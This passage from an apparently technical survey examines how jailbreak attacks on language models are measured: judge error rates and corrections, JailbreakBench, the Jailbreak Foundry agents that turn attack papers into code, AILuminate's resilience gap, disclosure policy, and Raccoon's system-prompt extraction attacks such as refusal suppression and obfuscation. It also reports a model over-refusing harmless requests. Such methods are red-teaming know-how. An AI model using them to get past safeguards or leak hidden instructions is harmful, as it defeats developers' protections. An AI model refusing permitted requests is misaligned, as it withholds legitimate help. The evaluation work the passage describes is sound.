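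To reduce labelling, a researcher might measure the judge's error rates on one model and apply them to another. In the example, using the first model's error rates to correct the second model's ASR gives (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%. This would widen the gap between two equally safe models from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this among judges that marked exam answers as right or wrong. On biology questions, the difference between TPR and FPR for the judge Mistral Large was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Using one set of error rates to compare the two models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one. Fiedler recommends reporting this difference separately for each model, with its uncertainty, before relying on any correction. The same arithmetic applies when judges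 label harmful content.

### The near-chance result in *A Coin Flip for Safety*

In March 2026, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues published *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit of jailbreak judges based on 6,642 human-labelled responses. They drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench and sent them to four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. The five attacks were GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, repeated sampling of the plain request, and GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide its search.

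Human labellers saw the original request and the response, and rated the response from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 (partial compliance with caveats) or higher counted as harmful. As in HarmBench, an attempt to help still counted as harmful even if it got the facts wrong. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses, and workers from Labelbox labelled the other 4,272 after passing a ten-question quiz. A check of 90 of the workers' assignments found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful.

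People labelled only responses that a fine-tuned judge model from the StrongREJECT team had scored above 0.5 out of 1. The researchers filtered this way because most attempts end in an obvious refusal, and Best-of-N alone can make 10,000 attempts per request. Even among these responses, the labellers found only 1,437 (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless. The paper swaps these two percentages and describes the set as fairly balanced, but it also reports that the number of responses falls as the rating rises, which fits a mostly harmless set.

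Nearly four in five of the StrongREJECT judge's positive verdicts in this collection were wrong. That figure depends on the mix of attacks and models the researchers labeled, so it isn't the judge's general error rate, but it is still much worse than the StrongREJECT team's own tests would suggest.

Schwinn and colleagues then compared the labels with the verdicts of four other judges: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. They used 2,746 of the responses, half harmful and half harmless for every pair of model and attack, so random guessing would average 50% accuracy. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to one of its captions.

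The judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic, and these factors interacted. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B. These responses were among the hardest to judge for Llama but not for Gemma. Responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall. Accuracy also differed between HarmBench's subject categories and between individual requests, so a test of many topics may detect most harm in the topics where the judge is best at recognising it.

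Making the judges stricter or more lenient wouldn't have helped much. On Llama's responses, JailJudge scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one between 48% of the time (for GCG-REINFORCE) and 64% of the time (for GCG), depending on the attack. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. When three of the four judges misjudged a response, the remaining judge's accuracy was as low as 17%.

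### How far the near-chance result reaches

The filter explains much of the difference from the 93.2% agreement that Mazeika and colleagues reported for the HarmBench classifier. If 800 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals that a judge always recognises, and the judge labels 57% of the other 200 correctly, its overall accuracy is 91%. A judge can therefore do well on an ordinary mixture of responses even if it does little better than chance on the hard ones.

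The audit is still relevant to reported success rates. An ASR counts only flagged responses, so the judge's accuracy on those matters more than how many refusals it labels correctly. But the near-chance figure comes from a selected, difficult set, so it doesn't show that judges are right only about half the time in general.

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (September 2026) got much better results from six judging methods on two other human-labelled sets. The first set has 400 responses from four models, including refusals. The HarmBench classifier matched the human labels on 88.3% of them, StrongREJECT's rubric on 89.5%, and JADES on 92.3%. JADES splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. The researchers who developed JADES also made this first set, so the two may share assumptions about what counts as a success, but JADES also did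 best on the second set.

That second set has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini and excludes refusals. Only 73 of them are successful jailbreaks, so a judge that never flagged anything would be right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, was right 85.5% of the time, but its precision was 64.7%, which means that more than a third of the responses it flagged were not successful jailbreaks.

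Still, Mu's figures imply that this judge would be right about 82% of the time on a set of half harmful and half harmless responses, so leaving out refusals and balancing the classes isn't enough to bring accuracy close to chance. Schwinn and colleagues also kept only responses that another judge had already marked harmful, rightly or wrongly, and many of these came from small models or from attacks that can garble the output. Mu used a newer model with 27 billion parameters for every method that needed a general-purpose judge, which probably helped as well.

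### Precision without recall

Schwinn and colleagues corrected attack success rates (ASR) by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it. This correction removes false positives but can't restore successes that the judge missed. The number of missed successes can't be estimated from their data because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT hadn't flagged.

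*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports a June 2026 comparison of four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. Three people had labeled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct. The judges were the HarmBench classifier and three small general-purpose models, which Gao gave a short rubric without tuning its wording.

Gao's figures imply that about 270 of the responses, or 45%, were harmful. The last two columns of this table use the same figures to give the rate each judge would have reported and that rate multiplied by the judge's precision. All values in the table are percentages.

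| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported ASR | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5 | 97.4 | 53 | 44 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0 | 64.8 | 36 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0 | 17.4 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9 | 5.9 | 3 | 3 |

Multiplying the raw rate by the judge's precision works well for the HarmBench classifier, which has very high recall. The same correction moves Phi-3.5-mini's estimate further from the true rate and barely changes the Qwen models' estimates, because their few positive verdicts are mostly right. Gao recommends that papers report the corrected rate alongside the raw one, but says the correction doesn't fix low recall.

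The full correction follows from counting one group in two ways. The share of all responses that are both harmful and flagged is the ASR times precision. It is also the true rate times recall. Setting these equal gives

$$\alpha = \mathrm{ASR} \times \frac{\mathrm{precision}}{\mathrm{recall}}$$

For Phi-3.5-mini, this is 0.36 × 0.81 / 0.648, or 45%. The result is also 45% for the other three judges, as it must be when precision and recall are calculated from the same responses as the ASR.

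Precision depends on how common harmful responses are, so a value from one set of responses can be badly wrong for another. In Gao's data, the HarmBench classifier's FPR works out at about 16%. With the same TPR and FPR on a safer model whose true rate is 5%, the measured ASR would be 20%, and only about a quarter of the positive verdicts would be right. Multiplying that 20% by the 83.5% precision from Gao's data would give 17%, more than three times the true rate. The formula that uses TPR and FPR would recover the 5%.

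Even the FPR may differ between target models. The HarmBench classifier seldom labels a plain refusal as a success, so its FPR on a given model depends on how that model declines. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks over several messages, compared its judges' labels with human labels separately for each target model. Its GPT-4.1 mini judge agreed with the human labels especially poorly on DeepSeek and Qwen3.

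The low recall of Gao's three general-purpose judges is also partly due to the choice of models and wording, so it is weak evidence about how a large model with a carefully tested rubric would perform. But papers do use small judges, and changing the judge model can greatly change the result. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, asked three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters whether responses complied with AdvBench requests. For I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, the reported ASR was 6% with Qwen 3.5 9B, 10% with Ministral 3 8B and 88% with Gemma 4 12B.

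Each judge also took part in its own run of the attack, so they didn't all score the same responses, and some of the 82-point range may reflect real differences between runs. Davis and colleagues reduced the range to 12 points with a different procedure. A model infers the request from the response alone, then compares this reconstruction, alongside several decoys, with the original request. Closer agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right, however. The procedure almost never counted a refusal as a success, but it missed many real successes because a harmful answer can contain too little information to reveal the request.

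Judges can also be manipulated. Gao and *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) both found that changing a response can make a judge call it safe even when its harmful content is intact.

### Many tries against a fallible judge

An any-of-K rate magnifies a judge's false positives, because a single one makes the whole request count as a success. If no response to a request is harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of a false success is

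$$1 - (1 - \mathrm{FPR})^K$$

Best-of-N can make 10,000 attempts, so even a judge that wrongly flags only one harmless response in 1,000 would almost certainly flag at least one. Missed successes matter less, because the judge needs to flag only one of them. If an attack produced five harmful responses, a judge with 65% recall would miss all five only about 0.5% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues' test of 100 responses per unmodified request shows this effect. A string search found at least one success for every request, while one researcher's informal reading found one for only about 42% of requests. If that reading is right, a false positive rate of just 1% per response would raise the measured success rate to about 79%, close to the rate obtained with the Generation Exploitation classifier. A classifier could therefore overstate the result this much and still score very well when tested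 on single responses.

Some attacks make the problem worse by using a judge's verdicts to choose among responses or guide the search, since they may then find responses that the judge wrongly labels harmful instead of ones that are. Schwinn and colleagues call this judge hacking, and it can happen without any intention to cheat. In their data, people's ratings of harm stayed roughly level as the attacks' searches progressed. However, the filter had already removed most refusals from every stage, so even an attack that turned refusals into harmful answers would have shown little improvement in the remaining responses.

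One remedy is to collect several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) turns this idea into a correction. If the judge's precision is $p$ and it flags $K_z$ responses to request $z$, then over $B$ requests

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{corrected}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{z=1}^{B}\left[1-(1-p)^{K_z}\right]$$

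With a precision of 22%, a request with one flagged response counts as 0.22 of a success, while a request with ten counts as 0.92. Multiplying the ASR by precision would count both as 0.22, which can understate the success of an attack that gets many flagged responses to the same request. The drop that Schwinn and colleagues found for Best-of-N may therefore be somewhat exaggerated.

The formula can also be too generous, because it treats the judge's errors as independent. If something about a request leads the judge to misread harmless answers to it, all ten flagged responses may be false positives. Schwinn and colleagues found consistent mistakes on some requests, which suggests that this happens.

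The researchers also released two datasets intended to improve evaluation. ReliableBench contains the 41 of their 100 HarmBench requests on which the judges were most often right, with an average accuracy of 70%. This figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the requests using the same labels. Using only these requests would also leave out harms that are hard to recognise, such as subtle propaganda, where better judges may be most needed. JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges agreed with the human label. It is useful for testing a new judge, but accuracy on it is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary responses.

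### What to report about a judge

A paper should report the judge's model, version and instructions, the score that counts as a success, and how the judge chooses among several responses. It should also state whether the same judge guided the attack, what written definition of success the human labellers used, and how often they agreed.

The human labels should come from the paper's own responses, with separate results for each target model and attack. Labelling only flagged responses gives precision but not recall, so people also need to read a random sample of the rest. The true rate is then

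$$\alpha = \mathrm{ASR}\times\mathrm{precision} + (1-\mathrm{ASR})\times m$$

where $m$ is the share of unflagged responses that are harmful. If a judge reports an ASR of 10%, 60% of its positive verdicts are right and 2% of the unflagged responses are harmful, the true rate is 7.8%. Precision alone would give 6%. The sample of unflagged responses can't be tiny, because finding no harm in 100 of them is still compatible with a share of about 3%.

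The paper should report the corrected rate beside the raw one, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the human labels. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend running the judge again on the same responses, and on versions with harmless changes such as different formatting, to see whether its verdicts change.

For an any-of-K rate, researchers can check the successes by having a person read the flagged responses to each request until they find one that is really harmful. This is often practical for a few hundred requests, and the paper can then report how many had a confirmed success. That count may miss a few successes that the judge never flagged, but false positives can't inflate it.

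## JailbreakBench, Jailbreak Foundry and AILuminate: keeping results reproducible and current

Even a carefully checked success rate applies only to the attacks and model versions tested. New attacks keep appearing, and a benchmark can cover each one only after someone has implemented it. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complained in *JailbreakBench* that many authors made this difficult by withholding their prompts, keeping their code private or testing commercial models that the provider could change at any time. If a second team got a different result, it couldn't tell whether the attack, the code or the model was the cause.

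### JailbreakBench's archive of attacks

JailbreakBench lists 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of them and took the rest from AdvBench, HarmBench and a competition whose requests later became part of HarmBench. Each request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, the counterpart to a request for a business plan for a fake charity is a question about businesses that have illegally misused donations.

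The harmless counterparts show which models avoid harm by refusing too much. Llama 2 7B Chat refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna 13B. This makes Llama 2's strong results on HarmBench look less impressive, since some of its resistance to attacks may come from a general tendency to refuse.

The benchmark's main novelty was a public archive of what Chao and colleagues call jailbreak artifacts. For each attack, it stores the exact prompts, the target model's responses, the judge's verdicts, the attack's settings and, in most cases, the number of queries. Anyone can check a result by sending the same prompts to the same open model. Researchers who distrust the judge can also rescore the stored responses with another judge without rerunning the attack.

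People who submit an attack to JailbreakBench must label it as white-box, black-box or transfer, and readers can filter the leaderboard by these labels. Submitters may not change the target model's system prompt or write the beginning of its answer. Every target runs at temperature zero and generates 150 tokens by default. Llama 3 70B judges the answers, and nobody may use it to develop an attack or a defence.

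These rules make results comparable within JailbreakBench, but not with results from other benchmarks. GCG succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat 3% of the time on JailbreakBench and 32.5% of the time on HarmBench. Chao and colleagues attribute GCG's lower rates to harder requests and a stricter judge, and the shorter answers may also have contributed. LAA, the random-search attack, still jailbroke Llama 2 90% of the time.

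Storing prompts also doesn't stop commercial models from changing. After Chao and colleagues released the artifacts, GCG's success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched them. The leaderboard therefore records the date of each test. An old result on a commercial model may describe a version that no longer exists, whereas results on open models can still be checked.

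The archive makes it easy to test a new defence by replaying old attacks, but Chao and colleagues warn against relying on this. An attacker can study a defence and change the attack until it works, so the success rate of a fixed attack set is a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

It is unclear whether anyone still updates the leaderboard. The 2024 plan for maintaining it relied on free hosting and on other researchers submitting attacks and defences. Its four standard target models date from 2023 and early 2024. Papers on new attacks, however, were still using the list of requests in late 2025.

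### Jailbreak Foundry: from a paper to working code

JailbreakBench depends on people submitting their attacks. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, instead had AI agents write the code for an attack from the paper that describes it. They presented the system at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It works in five steps:

1. A planner, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the whole paper and the authors' code, if they have published any. It writes a plan that lists the attack's steps, prompts and settings.
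2. A coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5, turns the plan into a module, a piece of code that plugs into a shared library. The library handles routine work such as sending messages and keeping logs.
3. An auditor, GPT-5.1 Codex, compares the module with the plan line by line without running it. If anything is missing or different, the coder revises the module, up to a fixed number of rounds.
4. The system runs the module with the requests, target model and judge from the original paper, as far as possible, and compares the success rates.
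5. If the new rate is more than ten points too low, another agent, Claude Code, looks for the cause and makes one attempt at a repair.

Writing a module took 28 minutes on average and 96 minutes at most. The shared library also shortened the code. For the 22 attacks with usable code from their authors, the modules total 9,549 lines, compared with 22,714 in the originals.

The coder and auditor work from the plan and don't read the paper, so a mistake in the plan can pass through both. Fang and colleagues tested this by replacing the planner with a weaker model, Kimi K2.5. The success rate of one complicated attack, GTA, fell from 100% to 46%, far below the 94% it reached with no planner. Two simpler attacks showed this pattern less strongly, and one did slightly better with the weaker planner.

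### How close the reproductions came

Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks, counting variants separately. On average, the reproduced success rate was 0.26 percentage points above the published one. This figure makes the reproductions sound more exact than they were, because overshoots and shortfalls cancel out. The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, was 5.7 points, and the gaps ranged from −16 to +20. (Recalculating from the success rates gives 5.9, because the gaps listed for three attacks don't match their rates.) Here are six of the 30:

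| Attack | Authors' code available | Published ASR (%) | Reproduced ASR (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | Yes | 68.0 | 88.0 | +20.0 |
| JailExpert | Yes | 76.0 | 90.0 | +14.0 |
| PAIR | Yes | 62.0 | 64.0 | +2.0 |
| GTA | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| SCP | No | 91.8 | 80.0 | −11.8 |
| ISA | Yes | 72.0 | 56.0 | −16.0 |

Some of this is probably due to chance. Many of the reproduced rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests tests of about 50 requests. At that size, a rate of 85% has a standard error of about five points, so two faithful runs of the same attack could easily differ by as much as the average gap.

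A more serious problem is that the repair step can only raise success rates. It runs only when a reproduction falls short of the published rate, and the system keeps the repaired module only if its success rate is at least as high as before. Five of the six attacks that went through this step improved, and the mean gap for all six shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Four other attacks overshot their published rates by 13.5 points or more, but this did not trigger a repair. Without the repairs, the mean deviation across all 30 attacks would have been between −1.5 and −2 points.

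Part of the improvement may be due to chance, since an attack that fell short through bad luck would tend to do better on a second run of the same code.

Overshoots can also mean that the module is no longer the same attack. Fang and colleagues attribute SATA-MLM's extra 20 points partly to stronger retries, which make the module an improved version of the original. Overshooting is arguably the better error when testing a model's safety, because a badly implemented attack makes every target look safe. But it weakens the claim that the published rates are reproducible.

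Besides comparing success rates, Fang and colleagues checked four modules by hand against the original code, and all four passed. One was ReNeLLM, whose success rate was 13.5 points higher than the original's even though its prompts and search procedure were nearly identical. A large gap can therefore come from chance or small differences in settings. GTA's 100% success rate is also weak evidence that its code is right, because a somewhat different attack might have succeeded every time too.

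### What the authors' code adds

Fang and colleagues reproduced five attacks with and without the published code to measure how much it helped. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers.

The benefit varied a lot between attacks. GTA gained 48.6 points, while EquaCode, which mainly fills in a template, gained 5.3. Papers often leave out details such as default settings, message formats and retry rules, and a complicated attack has more of these to get wrong. Fang and colleagues included the attacks with the largest overshoots among the five, so the average gain is probably larger than it would be for a random selection.

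The full set shows the same pattern. Reproductions of the eight attacks without usable code averaged 4.5 points below the published success rates, while reproductions of the 22 with code averaged 2.0 points above. This comparison is also imperfect, because six of the eight had published rates above 90%, which left little room to exceed them. Still, withholding code probably makes later tests of an attack weaker, and models tested with those weaker versions will look safer than they are.

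### Thirty attacks on ten models

To compare the attacks under equal conditions, Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 modules on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge.

GPT-5.1 had an average ASR of 29.5%, but the rates for individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. Six attacks never worked, including TAP, which had succeeded 86% of the time in the reproduction on GPT-4o. The two variants of JAIL-CON, which disguises the request, succeeded 94% and 90% of the time. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had a much lower average ASR of 9.13%, and 15 of the attacks never worked on it, but Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time and RTS-Attack 51.1%.

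The average describes an attacker who picks one of the 30 attacks at random, but a real attacker can try several and keep the one that works. Someone who tried all 30 on GPT-OSS-120B would succeed on at least 82% of the requests, since Mousetrap alone does that. A developer who saw only the 9.13% average might decide that the model needed no more work, even though two weaknesses account for almost half of that average.

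A model's average attack success rate also depends on which attacks are included. Without JAIL-CON's two variants, GPT-5.1's average would fall from 29.5% to 25.0%, although the model would be no safer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average of 78.8% is a fair summary because every attack succeeded at least half the time. Reporting the highest success rate and the share of requests on which any attack worked would prevent most of the confusion.

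Fang and colleagues also grouped the attacks by method. On GPT-5.1, attacks that generate many independent prompts averaged 50.9%, and attacks that revise their prompts in response to the target averaged 26.8%. On GPT-4, the first group averaged 45.0% and the second 71.5%. They conclude that the best strategy depends on the target.

This may be true, but the evidence from GPT-5.1 is weak. The first group has only five attacks, and two are the variants of JAIL-CON. The other three averaged about 23.5%, slightly below the group that uses feedback. The models differ more clearly on attacks that present the request as code, a query or an equation. These averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, though there are only three of them.

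Even with a single judge, the judge's error rate may differ between attacks and targets. GPT-4o judged its own answers, since it was one of the ten targets. The attacks had unequal numbers of tries because each kept the budget from its original paper. If a call to a model failed repeatedly, the system left that request out of the success rate, so an unreliable attack may have been scored only on the requests where it ran.

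The set of 30 attacks also leaves out a lot. In their conference slides, Fang and colleagues mention a collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024 alone. They included only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and the system can't yet handle white-box attacks such as GCG. The newest attack in the set dates from December 2025, more than half a year before the conference. Automation means updates take little work, but someone still has to run them. The project's public leaderboard accepts new attacks for this purpose.

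### AILuminate and the safety lost under attack

MLCommons, the industry consortium, takes a different approach in its AILuminate tests. It measures how much safety a model loses under attack. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. The test begins with 1,200 requests in twelve categories of hazard, which the target receives unchanged. The testers then apply every attack in their set to every request and judge the new answers with the same model. The result is the resilience gap:

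$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe rate without attack} - \text{safe rate under attack}$$

Across 39 text models, the safe rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack. Every model became less safe, and 35 dropped by at least one grade on the benchmark's five-grade scale. For five models that also accept images, the rate fell from 83.25% to 57.98%, but they faced only two attacks.

Subtracting the baseline avoids crediting the attack with questions the model would answer anyway, but a small gap can make a bad model look good. A model that falls from 50% safe to 45% has a gap of five points, while one that falls from 95% to 75% has a gap of 20, even though the second is safer both with and without the attack. The sexual-content category had the smallest gap of the twelve, 6.4 points, and also the lowest baseline safe rate. Readers need both safe rates as well as the gap, and MLCommons reports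 all three.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the judge made many mistakes. On human-labelled answers to attack prompts, it wrongly flagged 29.7% of the safe ones and missed 17.1% of the unsafe ones. These error rates can't apply to the unattacked requests, where the judge flagged only 20.1% of all answers. At the same false positive rate, it would have flagged about 29.7% even if every answer had been safe.

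If the error rates apply under attack, the true share of unsafe answers under attack was about 19%, roughly half the reported 40%. Some of the measured loss of safety may therefore come from the judge being less accurate on answers to attack prompts. The 19% is a rough estimate because the labelled set had only 921 items.

The gap also depends on the choice of attacks, because all of them count equally in the average. A few had a large effect across the models and the weakest had almost none, so adding more weak attacks would shrink the gap for every model. MLCommons also tested only models with public weights and published neither their names nor the attacks, so nobody can use the results to choose a model or to learn how well the leading commercial ones resist attack.

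MLCommons planned version 1.0 for early 2026. In February it published version 0.7, which describes a method but reports no scores. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that they hadn't measured the judge's reliability separately for each kind of attack, so publishing scores could mislead people. Withholding the scores was sensible, and the same objection applies to the scores from version 0.5.

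Their main proposal is to sort attacks by how they work, with each prompt in exactly one category, and to draw a balanced sample from the categories. This would make well-known techniques such as role-play less likely to crowd out others. MLCommons has described its work on version 1.0, but its public results page in June 2026 was still *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, so the scores from October 2025 seem to be its latest.

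### Fixed and changing attack sets

A fixed set of attacks lets researchers compare a new model with an old one, as long as developers haven't trained the new model on those attacks. Updating the set gives a better picture of current risks but makes scores from different dates hard to compare. For example, if a model resists 18 of 20 attacks and the benchmark's makers add ten new ones, six of which work, the share of attacks that work rises from 10% to 27%, although the model hasn't changed.

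Numbered versions solve most of this problem. Benchmark makers can keep the old attack set, run both the old and new sets on each new model, and report the results separately. Fang and colleagues plan to do this for Jailbreak Foundry. MLCommons' categories would also help, because a sample balanced across them can keep the mix of techniques similar when individual attacks change.

Several newer projects update their tests continually or keep parts of them secret. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, takes the attacks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from public red-teaming competitions and keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. It tests each new model release on its benchmarks. In November 2026, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

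FAR.AI's leaderboard, which estimates the price of a jailbreak, generates attacks by automatically recombining components of known ones (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*). This produces far more variety than a fixed list, but every attack still uses known components. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced another index on 1 December 2026. It combines four public tests with a new test of common attack techniques and, like JailbreakBench, measures whether models still answer harmless requests.

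### Whether to publish the attacks

JailbreakBench's archive of attack prompts lets others check its results, but it also gives working attacks to anyone who wants them. Chao and colleagues argued that releasing it was justified because most of the code was already public, search engines could supply most of the harmful information, and developers could train their models on the archive. They also showed the prompts to leading AI companies before publication. GCG's success rate on OpenAI's models later fell, which suggests that developers respond to attacks they know about.

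Their argument about search engines was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Models then could rarely give an attacker much information that a patient search wouldn't. Today's models can do difficult technical work, and Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 showed that some attacks get past the safeguards with almost no loss of the model's ability.

MLCommons went to the other extreme with version 0.5. Goel and colleagues described the attacks privately to the owners of the tested models and didn't name the papers the attacks came from. They follow the practice of coordinated disclosure in computer security, where a researcher tells a product's maker about a flaw and typically waits 30 to 90 days before publishing it. Coordinated disclosure normally ends with publication, but MLCommons has set no date for releasing its attacks. Outsiders can't check whether the set of attacks is representative or whether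 the code works properly.

The question is more pressing for Jailbreak Foundry, because it can turn a published description into a working attack in about half an hour. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this could help people misuse models. They have published their code but say they don't publish operational recipes for attacks. Publishing the code differs little from publishing recipes when the system is built to make attacks run, although people with bad intentions can also ask a general-purpose coding agent to implement a paper.

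The case for publishing attack prompts and code is strongest for old attacks on models with public weights, since the methods are already known and other researchers need the prompts to check the results. For attacks that still get dangerous help from a current model, the case is weakest, and Maple and colleagues recommend giving the prompts and code only to qualified auditors and testers. Benchmark makers could still publish the requests, the judge's instructions, the attack categories and the verdict on every response, and release the prompts once developers have fixed the weakness.

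## Raccoon: extracting an application's hidden instructions

Unlike a jailbreak test, a leakage test can score responses by comparing them with the hidden system prompt. *Raccoon* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to measure how easily attacks can extract system prompts from seven models.

Developers have commercial and security reasons for keeping a system prompt secret. Many products consist of a general-purpose model that anyone can rent and a prompt that makes it useful, so a competitor who gets the prompt can copy most of the product. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) mentions marketplaces where people buy and sell prompts. A leaked prompt can also help with later attacks. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) notes that it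 may describe the tools an application can use, its internal policies, and hidden checks meant to detect prompt injection. Some prompts contain passwords or access keys.

Not every developer wants to keep its system prompt secret, though. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Just Ask* that xAI has published Grok's, and they found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, output its own instructions on request. A leak is a failure only if the developer meant to prevent it, so Raccoon tests models both with and without an instruction to keep the prompt secret.

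### 197 prompts and 52 attacks

Raccoon's system prompts come from custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and can share. Wang and colleagues collected more than 48,000 of these GPTs from websites, drew 200 at random, and obtained the prompts of 197 by hand. The other three had expired links or were duplicates. If the researchers got the prompts by questioning the GPTs, which seems likely, then extraction had already worked on every GPT they could reach before the benchmark began.

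For the benchmark itself, they gave each of the 197 prompts to the target models and attacked it with messages from 14 categories. The categories rest on four broad ideas:

- Change the supposed situation, so that secrecy no longer seems to apply (cognitive hacking, context ignoring, context manipulation, special case).
- Steer the form of the answer towards compliance (prefix injection, refusal suppression, fill in the blank, few-shot prompting).
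- Disguise the request or the output (obfuscation, translation, payload splitting, defined dictionary).
- Distract the model or repeat the demand (distractor instructions, instruction repetition).

Two authors each wrote at least five attacks per category. Together they chose three per category, leaving out any that did badly in early trials, for a total of 42 single attacks. They also made ten compound attacks, one for each pair from a group of five categories. The five were the three categories that worked best on GPT-4-1106, one with middling results, and payload splitting, which hardly worked on any other model.

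The defences are 14 template passages that tell the model to guard its instructions. Wang and colleagues found them on Twitter, GitHub and in the 197 prompts themselves, so a few of the "undefended" prompts may already have contained one.

### How ROUGE-L recall detects a leak

ROUGE-L recall is the share of the system prompt's words that reappear in the response in the same order, though other words may come between them. If $p$ is the system prompt and $r$ the response, then

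$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(p,r)|}{|p|}$$

where LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. Raccoon counts an attack on a prompt as successful if the recall is above 0.8. The words of a defence template don't count as part of the prompt.

Suppose a recipe site's system prompt is "You help home cooks. Always recommend our own olive oil." It has ten words, and the table shows how the test would treat four responses.

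| Response | Matching words | Recall | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My instructions: You help home cooks. Recommend our own olive oil." | 9 | 0.9 | Leak |
| "I assist people cooking at home and suggest the house brand of olive oil." | 3 | 0.3 | No leak |
| A complete translation into Finnish | 0 | 0 | No leak |
| "You help home cooks. Never recommend our own olive oil." | 9 | 0.9 | Leak |

The test correctly accepts the first response despite the extra words at the beginning and one missing word. But it misses the paraphrase and the translation, either of which would reveal everything to a competitor. It also accepts the last response, which reverses the only instruction that matters.

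These mistakes also occur with more realistic prompts. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise coming events. A version that told the agent to refuse to do this scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, while one that conveyed the right task in different words and layout scored 27.

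The blind spot affects Raccoon's own obfuscation and translation attacks, which can ask for the system prompt in encoded form or in another language. Raccoon's formula compares the prompt with the response without decoding or translating it, so a complete leak of this kind would count as a failed attack. Raccoon therefore probably underestimates how often attacks in both categories succeed.

The test also gives every word equal weight. If a 1,000-word prompt contains a password, an attack that recovers only the password has a recall of about 0.001 and fails. An attack that recovers 810 words of filler succeeds, while one that recovers 790 fails.

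### Three susceptibility scores

Raccoon calculates the share of the 197 system prompts that each attack extracts, then combines these shares into three scores for each model. The maximum is the share extracted by the single best attack. The average is the mean of the shares extracted by the best attack in each category. The third score is the fraction of categories whose best attack extracts more than half of the prompts.

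If there were three categories and their best attacks extracted 90%, 60% and 10% of the prompts, the scores would be:

- maximum: 0.9
- average: (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53
- share of working categories: 2/3 = 0.67

The maximum is the most useful score for judging whether a prompt is safe, because an attacker needs only one method that works. The other two scores show how much choice the attacker has. Without a defence, for example, GPT-3.5-1106 had a maximum of 0.84 but a working share of only 0.07, so it was seriously vulnerable to about one category of attack. Llama-2-70b-chat had a maximum of 0.95 and a working share of 0.87, so most categories of attack worked on it.

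The published shares of single attacks that worked without a defence are all multiples of one fifteenth, and most can't be multiples of one fourteenth, so the calculation seems to have included a category beyond the 14 the paper lists. This would change the averages slightly but not the conclusions.

### Results with and without a defence

Raccoon tests single and compound attacks, each with and without a defence, for a total of four settings. The table gives the maximum for all four and the average for the two with a defence.

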